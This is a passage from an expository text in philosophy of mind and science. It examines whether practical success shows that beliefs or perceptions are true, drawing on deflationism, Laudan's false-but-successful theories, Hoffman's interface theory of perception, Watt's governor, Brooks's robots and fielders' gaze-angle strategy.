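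### Explaining success without correspondence

Rorty replied that "it works because it corresponds" explains no more than saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive power". He called such remarks "empty metaphysical compliments", harmless as praise for a successful inquirer. He also claimed that there is no practical difference between "it works because it's true" and "it's true because it works". Even if he is right, it is reasonable to ask why people succeed in finding water.

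Deflationists about truth have an answer. They hold that to call a sentence true is to say no more than the sentence itself says. Horwich (1998), in *Truth*, claims that trivialities like Tarski's about snow capture the whole of what truth is. The word "true" is useful because it lets us generalise, as in "everything she told the police was true". His explanation of a successful action, applied to the well, goes like this:

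1. She wants water.
2. She believes that going to the well will get her water.
3. People who want something, and believe that a certain action will get it, usually perform that action.
4. So she goes to the well.
5. Going to the well does get her water, because there is water in it.

She found the water because she believed it was at the well, and it was. This explanation involves a woman, a belief and a well, but no relation of correspondence. When we say that true beliefs help people get what they want, we are summing up many explanations of this form. Michael Williams, another deflationist, answers the no miracles argument in the same way. Doctors prevent cholera by cleaning the water supply because they believe dirty water spreads it, and it does.

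Many useful beliefs are not about how to achieve a goal. Engineers rely on the periodic table, for example, which contains no instructions. Horwich says engineers infer beliefs about means and ends from it, and that such beliefs are more likely to be true if the premises are true. Wrenn finds this second claim ambiguous. It could mean that conclusions from true premises are more often true than false, which is plausible. But to explain why truth helps, Horwich needs conclusions from true premises to be true more often than conclusions from false premises, and he gives no argument for that.

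Gamester (2017), in *Truth*, uses an imaginary game show to raise a more serious difficulty. The host puts a cheque for a million pounds in box X, and the contestant has to pick the right box.

- Alison chooses box X and wins the money.
- Bryan also chooses box X, but someone has secretly moved his cheque to box Y, and he goes home with nothing.
- Callum's cheque has moved to box Y too, and he too chooses box X. An eccentric billionaire in the audience, who loves box X, is so pleased that she gives him a million pounds.

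The deflationist's five steps apply equally well to Alison and Callum. Each wanted a million pounds and believed that choosing box X would bring it, and it did. But only Callum's success was a coincidence. Gamester argues that the deflationist cannot mark this difference, because the obvious way to do so is to say that Alison succeeded because her beliefs were true.

His example also counts against Rorty's claim about practical differences. Someone coaching the next contestant should teach her to find out where the cheque is, as Alison did. Callum's choice worked just as well, but it will work again only if the billionaire comes back.

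Wrenn (2021) replies in *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection* that deflationists can treat "true beliefs tend to promote success" as a real law. He thinks the law follows from the nature of belief, since believing that *p* partly consists in being disposed to act in ways that would succeed if *p*. Logicians can state this for every *p* without using the word "true", by generalising over sentences as ordinary logic generalises over objects. Everyday English has no such device, so we say "true" instead. According to Wrenn, the law explains Alison's success but not Callum's, because Callum acted on a false belief.

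That argument overlooks another of Callum's beliefs. He was wrong about the cheque, but he also believed that choosing box X would make him a millionaire, which was true, if only by luck. Wrenn's law therefore seems to apply to him as well. It would be better to compare what the contestants relied on with what made their choices pay. Alison's choice paid because the cheque was in box X, as she believed, while Callum's paid because of a billionaire he had never heard of. Gamester anticipates this answer and says that such a match between beliefs and facts is exactly the substantive relation that deflationists deny. But the comparison involves only a cheque, a billionaire and two people's beliefs, so it doesn't require a single relation that beliefs about cheques share with beliefs about love or the number 4.

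The deflationist's explanation starts from the fact that the woman believes there is water at the well. The deflationist must still explain what makes the woman's inner state that belief rather than another. Whitcomb, drawing on the philosopher Hartry Field, considers this the real difficulty behind Kitcher's argument. If the deflationist says that a belief gets its content from its causes, she has in effect accepted correspondence. She could turn to success semantics instead, but it has the problems described above. Either way, she faces the question of how inner states come to be about things, which Rorty was content to leave to psychologists.

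So the argument from success does not establish the general theory of correspondence that Rorty rejected. But the woman's habits of action get her water because there is water where they take her, and the argument does count against any pragmatist whose account of her coping leaves that out.

### False theories that work

A theory can be successful in practice without being true. Sailors have long found their way by treating the sky as a sphere of stars that turns around a stationary Earth. In this model, the angle of the sphere's north pole above the horizon equals the observer's latitude, so a sailor who sees the Pole Star about 40 degrees up is about 40 degrees north. The Earth is not stationary and the stars are not on a sphere, but the method works because it uses only the directions of the stars, which look the same whether the sky turns or the Earth does.

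Engineers send spacecraft to the Moon using Newton's mechanics, although physicists have replaced it with Einstein's. At the speed of a craft leaving for the Moon, about 11 kilometres per second, relativity changes the results by about one part in a billion, or less than a metre over the whole distance. Satellite navigation, however, does need a correction for relativity. Clocks on the satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second a day on clocks on the ground, an effect that Newton's theory does not allow for. If engineers ignored it, calculated positions would drift by around ten kilometres a day.

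Newton's theory is approximately true in its numbers, but it is not clear how its description of gravity could be nearly the same as Einstein's. Newton's theory treats gravity as a force that bodies exert on each other across space, while Einstein's treats it as a matter of the geometry of space and time. The case for approximate truth is weaker still for the Earth-centred model of the sky, since nobody would call it approximately true that the stars go round the Earth. In machines too, successful prediction may not show that the underlying description is right. Neural networks trained on planetary orbits have made good predictions without learning Newton's law.

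The American philosopher Larry Laudan made the general case in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). He listed a dozen once-successful theories that scientists now reject, and said he could easily add more. His list includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning things were thought to give off), caloric (a fluid thought to be heat) and the ether (a medium thought to carry light). If phlogiston and the ether don't exist, Laudan argued, theories about them can hardly be approximately true, so something other than truth must explain their success.

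Some of his examples are weak. Doctors who believed in the humours had a poor record of curing people, and the no miracles argument is most persuasive when a theory predicts something new and surprising. But the ether is a strong example even by that standard. In 1818 the French physicist Augustin Fresnel entered a competition with a theory of light as a wave in the ether. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, thought the theory absurd and worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc. François Arago tried the experiment and found the spot.

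Realists such as Kitcher reply that a theory's success supports only the parts of the theory that contributed to that success. Physicists gave up the ether but kept much of Fresnel's mathematics, which describes how waves add up and cancel out. On this view, Fresnel's theory was true in the respects he relied on, just as an Earth-centred model of the sky gives the correct directions of stars.

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford has objected that realists pick out the working parts of a theory with hindsight. Decades after Fresnel, James Clerk Maxwell, a leading theorist of light, wrote that there could be no doubt that a material substance filled the space between the planets. He would surely have counted the ether among the working parts. The claim that successful theories are true in "the respects used" also becomes trivial if that phrase just means whichever respects turned out to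 be right, since it would then hold for every successful theory.

The reply can avoid this if we can identify the working parts without first knowing which parts are true. We can do so with Ophelia's map by altering one entry at a time and seeing which changes send her astray. Similarly, we can check on paper which of a theory's assumptions a prediction needs. Poisson's calculation requires light from different points around the disc to add up or cancel like waves, but it doesn't require any particular account of what is waving. A physicist could have noticed this in 1818, even if he found a wave without a medium unthinkable. So the narrower inference has some content, though it supports much less than Putnam wanted.

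Kitcher has tried to recover more, with an argument modelled on Galileo's defence of the telescope. Galileo checked that his telescope was reliable for things on Earth, and saw no reason why it should be less reliable for things in the sky. Whitcomb explains that Kitcher similarly thinks we can check that success goes with truth where we can observe the facts, and then extend the rule to things that nobody can observe. But Laudan's list suggests that the rule is less reliable there. A plausible reason is that anyone can check Ophelia's map by looking at the brook, whereas the ether's supporters could test it only through its predictions, which came out right for reasons that had little to do with the ether.

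How strongly success supports a belief also depends on how accurate the belief has to be for the task. A sailor who only wants to find her latitude can believe almost anything about how far away the stars are and still reach port. But if she wanted to send a probe to one of them, believing that they all lie on one sphere would make her fail.

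## Whether evolution favours accurate perception

An animal inherits its senses from ancestors that survived and bred. Perceiving its surroundings accurately helps it to survive only by improving what it does. Evolution therefore offers a test of whether success and accuracy are linked. They are if accurate senses tend to spread because they lead to better choices. Most vision scientists have assumed that accurate senses do spread in this way. Stephen Palmer, for example, wrote in a standard textbook that vision is "useful only if it is reasonably accurate".

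Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, thinks evolution does not favour accurate perception. He compares perception to a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon lets someone open a file, though nothing in the machine is blue and rectangular, and a screen that showed the actual circuits would be much harder to use. According to his interface theory of perception, our senses likewise guide action well because they hide what the world is like.

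### Two signals and two needs

Suppose an animal eats plants that contain between 0 and 10 units of a mineral. For most of the year 5 units is best, since too little starves the animal and too much poisons it. Its senses can produce only two signals. In a low/high coding, one signal covers 0–4 and the other 5–10. In a middle/outside coding, one covers 3–7 and the other covers everything else.

If the animal has to choose between a plant with 5 units and one with 9, the low/high coding gives the same signal for both, so only the middle/outside coding lets it choose well. But suppose that in the laying season more is always better, and the animal has to choose between plants with 1 and 9 units. Both amounts count as "outside", so only the low/high coding helps.

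The table gives the average payoff when the animal picks between two random plants and every amount is equally likely. For most of the year, the payoff is 5 minus the distance between the amount and 5. In the laying season, the payoff equals the amount.

| What the animal can detect | 5 is best | More is better |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.27 | 5.00 |
| Low or high | 2.40 | 6.36 |
| Middle or outside | 2.97 | 5.00 |
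| The exact amount | 3.18 | 6.82 |

When 5 is best, moving the boundary between low and high raises the average slightly, but never above 2.62. When more is better, the middle/outside coding is no better than choosing at random.

Hoffman would call the low/high coding veridical, or truthful, because it preserves an order found in the world, with every amount that triggers "high" larger than every amount that triggers "low". The middle/outside coding doesn't preserve that order, but it correctly separates amounts between 3 and 7 from the rest. It would be in error if a plant with 9 units triggered the "3–7" signal. So a coding can fail Hoffman's test for truth without misrepresenting anything. Much of the debate is about which true distinctions an animal's senses will make.

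Exact perception does best in both columns, and a similar pattern holds more generally. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, went through every way of grouping the states of a four-state world and compared each grouping with its finer versions. The finer version allowed better choices in 90 of the 135 comparisons and equally good ones in the other 45. It can never do worse, because an animal can ignore a distinction it doesn't need. An animal with less information can do better only if it draws different distinctions, not just fewer of the same ones, or if information takes resources to gather or use.

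### Charging for information

Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, simulated evolution with such a cost. In their main game, two animals took turns to choose among three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of a resource. The payoff was highest at 50 units and fell away on both sides. Three kinds of animal competed:

- "Truth" perceived the exact amount in each territory.
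- The "critical realist" perceived three categories that followed the order of the amounts.
- The "interface" animal also perceived three categories, but they followed the payoffs, so that one category could cover both very small and very large amounts.

Each bit of information an animal gathered reduced its payoff. Perceiving three territories exactly takes about 20 bits, whereas sorting them into three categories takes fewer than 5. An animal's remaining payoff determined how common its kind would be in the next generation.

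When there was no penalty for gathering information, truth animals outcompeted interface animals. Against an interface opponent, truth animals earned 64.5 on average and interface animals earned 61.8. But when the penalty for information exceeded about 4.3 per cent of the truth animals' expected payoff, the interface animals drove them to extinction. With 30 resources in each territory, a penalty of 0.5 per cent was enough to cause this. The critical realists died out whenever interface animals were present.

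Mark and colleagues claimed only that selection can drive truthful perception to extinction, and they listed ways in which their simulations were unrealistic, including an environment that never changed and animals that never learned. A later summary, *The Interface Theory of Perception*, drops most of these caveats and claims that truthful perceptions are "never more fit" than equally complex ones tuned to fitness. For an animal with a single task, this is true almost by definition. If a coding gives the highest fitness possible with three categories, no truthful coding with three categories can give more.

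### The theorem

Hoffman's group then looked for a general proof. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2021) compares two organisms with the same senses. Both know how likely each state of the world is before any signal arrives and how much fitness it would yield. When they receive a signal *x*, both use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability P(*w* | *x*) of each state *w*. They differ in how they use these probabilities.

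1. The "Truth" organism takes the single most probable state for each signal, looks up the payoff of that state, and chooses the option with the highest.
2. The "Fitness-only" organism works out the expected payoff of each signal, which is the sum of P(*w* | *x*) × *f*(*w*) over all states, where *f*(*w*) is the payoff of state *w*. It chooses the option with the highest sum.

Suppose a brown fruit has a 40 per cent chance of being a kind worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance of being each of two worthless kinds, while a green fruit is always worth 6. An agent using the Truth strategy takes the brown fruit to be the most likely kind, worth 10, so it picks brown and gets 4 on average, whereas a Fitness-only agent picks green and gets 6.

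The fitness-only strategy can never do worse on average. By the theorem, the chance that it does strictly better, over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of signals. This minimum is 80 per cent with 11 signals and 99.8 per cent with 1,001.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The Fitness-only strategy needs accurate probabilities for every state of the world to calculate expected payoffs, whereas the Truth strategy keeps only the most probable state. Fitness-only therefore uses more information about the world than Truth does. The theorem shows that acting on a single best guess is unwise when the stakes are uneven, which few defenders of accurate perception would deny. Hoffman could answer that evolution might build the right preference for green fruit into an animal that calculates nothing. This is quite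 possible, but such an animal has only a good policy for the fruits its ancestors met. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) similarly objects that the theorem is circular, since evolution favours whatever improves fitness, and that it gives no guidance on how to find the features that do.

Another paper from Hoffman's group, *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020), argues that payoffs hardly ever preserve the structure of the world, so senses shaped by payoffs can't represent that structure. The argument relies on counting the ways to assign payoffs from 0 to 10 to the eleven possible amounts of the mineral. There are about 285 billion, and only about one in 400,000 makes the payoffs move in one direction as the amount increases.

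But counting in this way treats every assignment as equally likely, including those in which 5 units are ideal, 6 are deadly and 7 are ideal again. The paper defends equal weights as the only unbiased choice and challenges critics to explain why natural selection would require any others. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) provide an answer in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, where they point out that perceiving the amount would be useless if payoffs varied randomly from one amount to the next. Animals develop a sense for something when similar amounts of it have similar effects. A payoff that rises smoothly to a peak and then falls still fails Hoffman's test, because it doesn't preserve the order of the amounts, but it does give animals a reason to perceive which amounts are close together.

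### When needs change

The animal in the table has two needs, and the coding that serves it best for most of the year is useless in the laying season. Several critics have based arguments on cases like this.

The philosopher Manolo Martínez rebuilt Hoffman's model with four signals. With a single payoff curve peaking in the middle of the scale, he reproduced Hoffman's result, as the best interface coding scored 0.67 and the best coding that kept the order scored 0.48. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, he then made one change, based on bark beetles, which choose trees by both smell and bark colour. In his model, a weak smell is best on dark trees and a strong smell on light ones. The beetle's smell signal has to be produced without information about the colour, which arrives separately through the eyes.

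An interface coding tuned to light trees alone now earned about 0.40, and one tuned to both kinds earned 0.44. The best coding earned 0.66. It ranked smells from weak to strong and left the rest of the beetle to decide which was wanted. Some of this advantage comes from the beetle's decision rule, which can read the ranking only forwards or backwards and so suits ordered signals. Even so, the example shows why a sense that supplies only part of the information needed for a decision might do better to track the smell than its value, since the value depends on the rest of the information.

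Berke and colleagues simulated animals whose perceptual coding evolved. Each coding sorted eleven amounts of a resource into red and green, and about one in a hundred of the 2,048 possible codings preserved the order of the amounts. Each animal made 100 choices in its life, and each choice might involve a different task with its own payoffs. The animal always knew the current task and could adjust its choice to it, but it couldn't change which amounts looked red. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of tasks.

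Order-preserving codings came to dominate in 8 per cent of the runs with one task, 12 per cent with five, more than half with 200 and 97 per cent with 2,000. Two tasks could be enough if their payoff curves differed sufficiently. When the curves overlapped by half, 91 per cent of the runs ended with an order-preserving coding, compared with only a tenth when they overlapped almost completely.

These results depend on perception staying the same when goals change. If food looked different to a hungry animal and to a thirsty one, evolution could tune a separate interface to each need. Berke and colleagues argue that human perception doesn't work like this, since someone who has measured the lines in a visual illusion still sees them as unequal, but they admit that the question is controversial. Their conclusion that people "perceive the world as it is, after all" goes too far, because most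 of their winning animals divided the scale roughly in half and could only tell more from less.

*Between Interface and Truth*, a 2026 preprint, argues more exactly that when one fixed coding has to serve many tasks, selection favours "ecological veridicality", which means preserving only the distinctions those tasks require. If an animal does best with 5 units of a resource, and 3 and 7 units are worth the same to it, it has no need to tell 3 from 7. If it also has a laying season, when it needs a different amount, it does need to tell them apart. More varied needs require finer distinctions, up to the limit of what the animal's nervous system can hold. A theorem discussed later gives a related result for artificial agents with many goals.

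Hoffman's group had considered several needs before most of this work. Berke and colleagues report that Hoffman and a co-author wrote in 2012 that there was "no principled reason why" more payoff functions should produce truthful perception, but left the question open until someone had modelled it. In a reply to other critics, the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, the group insisted that no kind of truthful perception can compete with an interface that is sufficiently tuned to fitness. This could be correct without supporting their position, because when needs are varied enough, the interface best tuned to fitness also preserves the order of things in the world.

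The cognitive scientist Shimon Edelman accepts that percepts need not resemble objects, but argues that they can be truthful about the relations between objects and that evolution should favour this. Spatial relations are a good candidate for truthful perception because an animal uses the same distances to feed, flee and get home. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), a study of bees and bats, likewise holds that in perceiving space "fitness needs truth".

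### False alarms

The winning animals described so far need not misperceive anything. A better reason to expect false perceptions is that some errors do much more harm than others.

Suppose a rabbit hears a rustle. Running away uses 1 unit of energy whether or not a fox is there, and if the rabbit stays when there is a fox, it loses the equivalent of 100 units. If *p* is the probability of a fox, a rabbit that stays loses 100*p* on average, so it should run whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. If one rustle in twenty is a fox, the rabbit should run from all of them. Over twenty rustles it uses 20 units, while a rabbit that always stayed would lose 100, even though there is no fox nineteen of those times. Psychologists call this error management, and it is also why people accept smoke alarms that go off when someone makes toast.

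A rabbit that runs when there is no fox may have accurately registered a small chance of one, and run because a small chance is enough. Or it may have evolved a useful false belief that a fox is there. An observer who saw only its behaviour could not tell which. Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett raised this problem in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009). They argued that a case counts as an adaptive false belief only if it is more than a cautious way of acting, and if the false belief is useful in itself rather than a by-product of a system that errs on the safe side. Of the candidates they examined, only positive illusions met both conditions. An example is a slightly inflated opinion of one's own abilities, which may encourage people to keep trying.

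Accuracy can still be useful when one kind of error is more harmful than the other. A rabbit that could tell a fox from the wind would run once in twenty rustles and use 1 unit instead of 20. Selection would favour better hearing unless it used more than the 19 units it saved.

### Whether the argument undermines itself

Hoffman and his colleagues claim much more than that our senses are selective. *Objects of consciousness* (2014) grants that something in the world makes us perceive a lion, but holds that it almost surely doesn't resemble a lion. According to *Interfacing consciousness* (2024), when someone sees an apple, the probability that an apple is really there, regardless of how anyone observes it, is "almost certainly zero".

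The theory of evolution, however, describes organisms that compete for food in space and time, and biologists came to accept it by observing organisms. One of Hoffman's own examples is an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with brown beer bottles. Biologists could recognise this as a mistake only because they could tell a bottle from a beetle. If their perceptions are as misleading as Hoffman's theory implies, the evidence for evolution, which is its main premise, is in doubt.

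*Fusions of Consciousness* (2023), also from Hoffman's group, asks how natural selection can be consistent with the denial that space and time are fundamental. One possible defence is that the theorem needs only an abstract core of Darwinism, in which things copy themselves with variations and those with higher payoffs leave more copies. Because this core does not refer to particular organisms or to space, the mathematics can stand without them. But it still has to be shown that our senses evolved by such a process, and the evidence for that comes through the senses.

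The argument might instead be a *reductio*, which assumes that we perceive organisms accurately and concludes that we don't. This is a legitimate way to attack the assumption, but rejecting the assumption also removes the reason to think that natural selection shaped our senses, and therefore the reason to think that they are an interface. We would be left with a general doubt about perception, which is much older than Hoffman's theory.

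Rorty's appeal to Darwin avoids this difficulty, because he did not think there was a reality in itself for our senses to hide. The more modest view that evolution gave us senses for the distinctions our ancestors needed avoids it too. On that view, a biologist watching a male jewel beetle can be right about a bottle that the beetle gets badly wrong.

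## How a system can control its surroundings without modelling them

The jewel beetle finds mates using a few simple cues, and some machines work with even fewer. A few of these machines have led philosophers and engineers to believe that intelligent behaviour needs much less internal modelling than psychologists have supposed.

### Watt's governor

Eighteenth-century factory owners needed steam engines to turn at a steady speed, but an engine speeds up when workers disconnect a machine from it and slows down when the steam pressure drops. James Watt solved the problem with a device that millers already used in windmills. The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle, which carries two hinged arms with a heavy ball at the end of each. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, which closes as the arms rise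 and opens as they fall. An engine that runs too fast therefore gets less steam and slows down.

At a steady speed, light arms of length *l* settle at an angle θ from the vertical, where cos θ = *g*/(*l*ω²). Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. Arms 30 centimetres long hang at 45 degrees when the spindle makes 65 turns a minute. A 10 per cent increase in speed raises them to 54 degrees, which moves the linkage and narrows the opening for the steam.

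In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one. The computational governor measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change, works out how far to move the valve, moves it, and starts again. Watt's governor has no such steps. The engine's speed continuously affects the arm angle, and the arm angle continuously affects the speed through the valve. Van Gelder suggested that a mind might be related to its surroundings in much the same way. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), he summed up his view in the slogan "cognitive agents are dynamical systems", meaning sets of quantities that change together over time. He defended it as an open empirical hypothesis.

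Van Gelder denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. He pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, and that correlation alone would not make the angle represent the speed. The correlation is also inexact, because the arms lag behind whenever the engine's speed is changing. His main reason was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he considered too subtle for the concept of representation to describe.

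Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the angle does represent the speed. Steam pressure turns the flywheel, centrifugal force raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to encode the speed in a form that could. Bechtel argued that the angle is therefore more than a correlate of the speed, because the valve mechanism uses it for what it indicates. The angle lags behind the speed, but a representation can be late and therefore partly wrong. Bechtel also saw no reason why a thing could not represent something it affects.

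Bechtel has a good case under the conditions that Millière and Buckner set out. The angle of the arms carries information about the engine's speed, the valve mechanism uses that information, and the information can be wrong. If the belt that drives the spindle slips off, the arms drop as though the engine had stopped, the valve opens wide, and the engine races. But an engineer could predict all of this from the mechanical description without saying that the angle represents anything. Ramsey's objection to calling relays representations therefore applies here too. Further tests on a steam engine would not settle the matter, because the two sides agree about how the governor works but disagree about what a state must do to count as a representation.

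They can agree about the prediction claim. The governor contains no state from which one could work out how quickly the engine would respond to a given valve opening. One can still describe the governor as if it made predictions, as *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) does by reinterpreting it in terms of active inference, a theory in which organisms perceive and act to reduce errors in their predictions. But this description comes from an outside observer, and even if it fits the governor's behaviour perfectly, it does not mean that the governor contains a model of the engine.

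### Brooks's layered robots

In the 1970s, mobile robots typically built a detailed model of the room, planned a route through it, moved a little and began again. The Stanford Cart, one of the best known, took ten to fifteen minutes to move each metre. If someone moved a chair while it was calculating, its plan was based on the chair's old position.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out to build robots without a central model. He divided control into layers. Each layer connected sensors to motors by a short path and produced a complete behaviour, even if only a simple one. His first such robot, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers.

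| Layer | What drives it | What it does | How it overrides the layer below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Sonar echoes | Halts if something is dead ahead, and moves away from anything near | It is the lowest layer |
| Wander | A timer | Chooses a random heading every ten seconds or so | Adds the push from nearby obstacles to its heading, and substitutes the result for the lower layer's steering command |
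| Explore | Sonar echoes from distant open space, and the turning of the wheels | Heads for the open space | Substitutes its own heading for the random one |

With only its lowest layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone walked up to it, and then moved away. The higher layers gave it somewhere to go. They briefly overrode particular commands from the lower layers but never switched those layers off, so Allen still stopped for an obstacle when a higher layer contributed nothing useful.

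Another robot from the same laboratory, Herbert, took empty drink cans from people's desks. Its behaviours were triggered mostly by physical events that it sensed. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. The hand needed no signal from the rest of the robot that the arm had arrived at a can, because the can broke the beam. The hand would close just as well on a can that somebody held out to it.

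Brooks also built a six-legged robot called Genghis. According to the website A History of AI, at a 1988 NASA workshop on exploring other planets he argued for swarms of cheap robots instead of one expensive rover. To show that this could work, he built Genghis with two people in twelve weeks. It weighed under a kilogram and used model-aeroplane servos to move its legs. Any leg off the ground swung forward, and a simple sequencer lifted the legs in turn, so the robot walked. Another layer kept the legs still until heat sensors at the front detected a person, whom Genghis then followed.

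Brooks summed up the approach in the slogan "The world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that can look again does not need to remember what it saw. In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation", he argued that explicit models of the world get in the way of simpler kinds of intelligence.

The title of Brooks's paper overstates how far his robots did without representation. Allen's lowest layer combined sonar echoes into a rough map of the obstacles around it, and its top layer used the turning of the wheels to keep track of a heading when obstacles forced it off course. A historical review, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020), quotes Brooks's later remark that critics often take the paper to advocate no representation at all. He rejected a general-purpose model that the whole system consults,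 with an entry for every object and its identity over time, but he allowed that a single layer might extract the few features it needed. His robots are therefore evidence against the view that a robot needs a detailed central model to get around an office, but they do not show that it can manage without any inner states that represent things.

### Running to catch a ball

People also succeed at some tasks by responding to a single quantity. In 1968 the American physicist Seville Chapman noticed that a fielder trying to catch a high ball could judge whether she was in the right place from how her angle of gaze changed. The fielder would not need to calculate the landing point, which depends on the ball's speed and angle and on air resistance.

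Suppose the ball flies straight towards her at horizontal speed *u* and will come down at her eyes. It starts at eye height and takes *T* seconds. Ignoring air resistance, at time *t*:

- The ball is still a horizontal distance *u*(*T* − *t*) away.
- Its height above her eyes is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), which is zero at the start and at the end, as it should be.
- The tangent of her angle of gaze, α, is the height divided by the distance. The factor (*T* − *t*) cancels, so tan α = *gt*/(2*u*).

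The tangent therefore rises at the constant rate *g*/(2*u*). If the ball will land anywhere else, the rate varies during the flight. The table shows tan α for a fielder who stands still while a ball with a horizontal speed of 15 metres a second stays up for 3 seconds.

| Where the ball will land | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m in front of her | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
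| At her eyes | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 5 m behind her | 0.39 | 0.98 | 2.45 |

So she should run forwards if the rise is slowing down and backwards if it is speeding up. If she keeps the rate constant, she will meet the ball without having calculated where. Her horizontal distance from the ball always equals the ball's height divided by tan α. As long as tan α keeps rising steadily from a positive value, it is still positive and finite when the height reaches zero, so the distance must reach zero at the same moment.

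McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball...*, pointed out that this second argument doesn't depend on the shape of the ball's path, so it still holds when air resistance shortens the flight. It also holds for any constant rate, so the fielder can watch the ball for a moment and keep whatever rate she has by then, provided she can run fast enough. Popular accounts sometimes give a simpler rule, which is to keep the angle itself constant. This works poorly while the ball is still rising, because it can make a fielder back away from a ball that will drop in front of her.

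McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled fielders, including a professional footballer and a professional-level cricketer. A bowling machine 45 metres away fired about 50 balls at each one at unpredictable speeds, landing them up to 10 metres in front or behind. The fielders' running speeds followed no common pattern. They accelerated all the way on long runs, but accelerated and then slowed down on short ones. Yet the tangent of the gaze angle rose at a nearly constant rate throughout. The tangent's acceleration differed reliably from zero in only three of a sample of 42 successful catches. When one fielder started too slowly and missed, he kept accelerating until the ball went over his head, as the rule implies he should.

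Unless they had only a metre or two to go, the fielders were also still moving when they made the catch, rather than running to the landing point and waiting. In a second experiment, the machine fired some balls at a steeper angle, so that they landed at about the same distance but took roughly four seconds instead of three. The fielder used the extra second to run more slowly. McLeod and Dienes thought slowing down would be needlessly risky if he knew where the ball was going, so they took it to suggest that he didn't know. They acknowledged that they had not tested his knowledge directly. McLeod, Reed and Dienes later noted that the rule only brings a fielder within reach of the ball, and that a different strategy guides the hands.

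A simulated catcher that does have a model of the ball's flight can run in the same way. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) describes a catcher with a predictive model of the flight with random disturbances, vision that became less precise away from the centre of gaze, and a running ability based on the sprinter Usain Bolt's. At every step, the program planned a sequence of movements to minimise a weighted sum of the final distance from the ball, the uncertainty about where things were, and the effort of running, then carried out only the first movement. It was not instructed to control its angle of gaze, but when it started about 6 metres from where the ball would land, tan α rose in a straight line, about as precisely as in experiments with people.

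Given this result, the fielders' lack of hurry is weaker evidence that they do not know where the ball will land. A catcher who knew might still run slowly to save effort, and the simulation included a penalty for effort. The result does not show that people plan this way, because the simple rule produces the same running with far less computation. Skilled players also do badly when asked to predict where a ball will land, although people may be unable to report predictions that guide their running.

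The two explanations imply different behaviour when the ball is too fast for a fielder to keep watching it. People run backwards more slowly than forwards, so a fielder may be able to reach a long ball only by turning away from it. She then cannot follow the rule, because she can no longer see the angle. In this case the simulated catcher turned its back, sprinted towards the predicted landing area and looked round when it was close. Its path violated the gaze rule and three related rules from the literature. Belousov and colleagues quote an observation that the best baseball outfielders do much the same, so at least some people seem able to predict where a ball will go.

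They then varied how reliable the predictions were and how long the catcher took to react. With reliable predictions and slow reactions, it ran straight to where it expected the ball. With less reliable predictions, it looked round more often. A baseball outfielder has about three seconds and can ignore a reaction time of a fifth of a second, but the catcher behind the batter often has only a fraction of a second. The best strategy also depends on the goal. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives the best ways to pursue a target that moves at a constant velocity. These range from heading straight to its predicted location to chasing its current one, depending on the weights given to effort, closeness to the target and delay in the objective.

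### When the senses do not supply the answer

Watt's governor and the gaze rule work because the senses, or some mechanical equivalent, always supply a quantity that reflects the combined effect of the relevant causes. The controller can respond to this quantity without identifying the causes. The governor's arms fall when the engine slows, whether because of a heavy load or poor coal, and wind that holds a ball back affects the angle of gaze. Allen avoids obstacles in a similar way, since an echo indicates that something is close, whatever it is.

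The response must also suit the surroundings. If Watt had connected the linkage the wrong way round, the governor would have given a fast engine more steam. In that sense the governor fits the engine. It takes more argument to show that the governor must contain a model of the engine, a conclusion that readers of the good regulator theorem often draw.

In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called the problems where this kind of control fails "representation-hungry". Some require the agent to deal with things that are absent or may never exist, as when someone plans a holiday. Others require it to respond to an abstract property that has no consistent effect on the senses. A robot librarian that collects overdue books can't recognise them by colour or shape, because all they have in common is that their due dates have passed.

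A robot in the kitchen can't sense the details of the study, and Brooks's group faced this problem in its own laboratory. Maja Matarić, then a student of Brooks, gave a robot called Toto a map so that it could return to places it couldn't see. Toto had layers like Allen's, and it built the map as it followed walls with its sonar and compass, assigning a small unit of its program to each landmark and linking the units for neighbouring landmarks. When someone chose a destination, a signal spread from that landmark's unit through the links, and Toto followed the signal back to the landmark. Shea's account of place cells in rats applies quite well to Toto, whose links matched the layout of the rooms and guided it through them.

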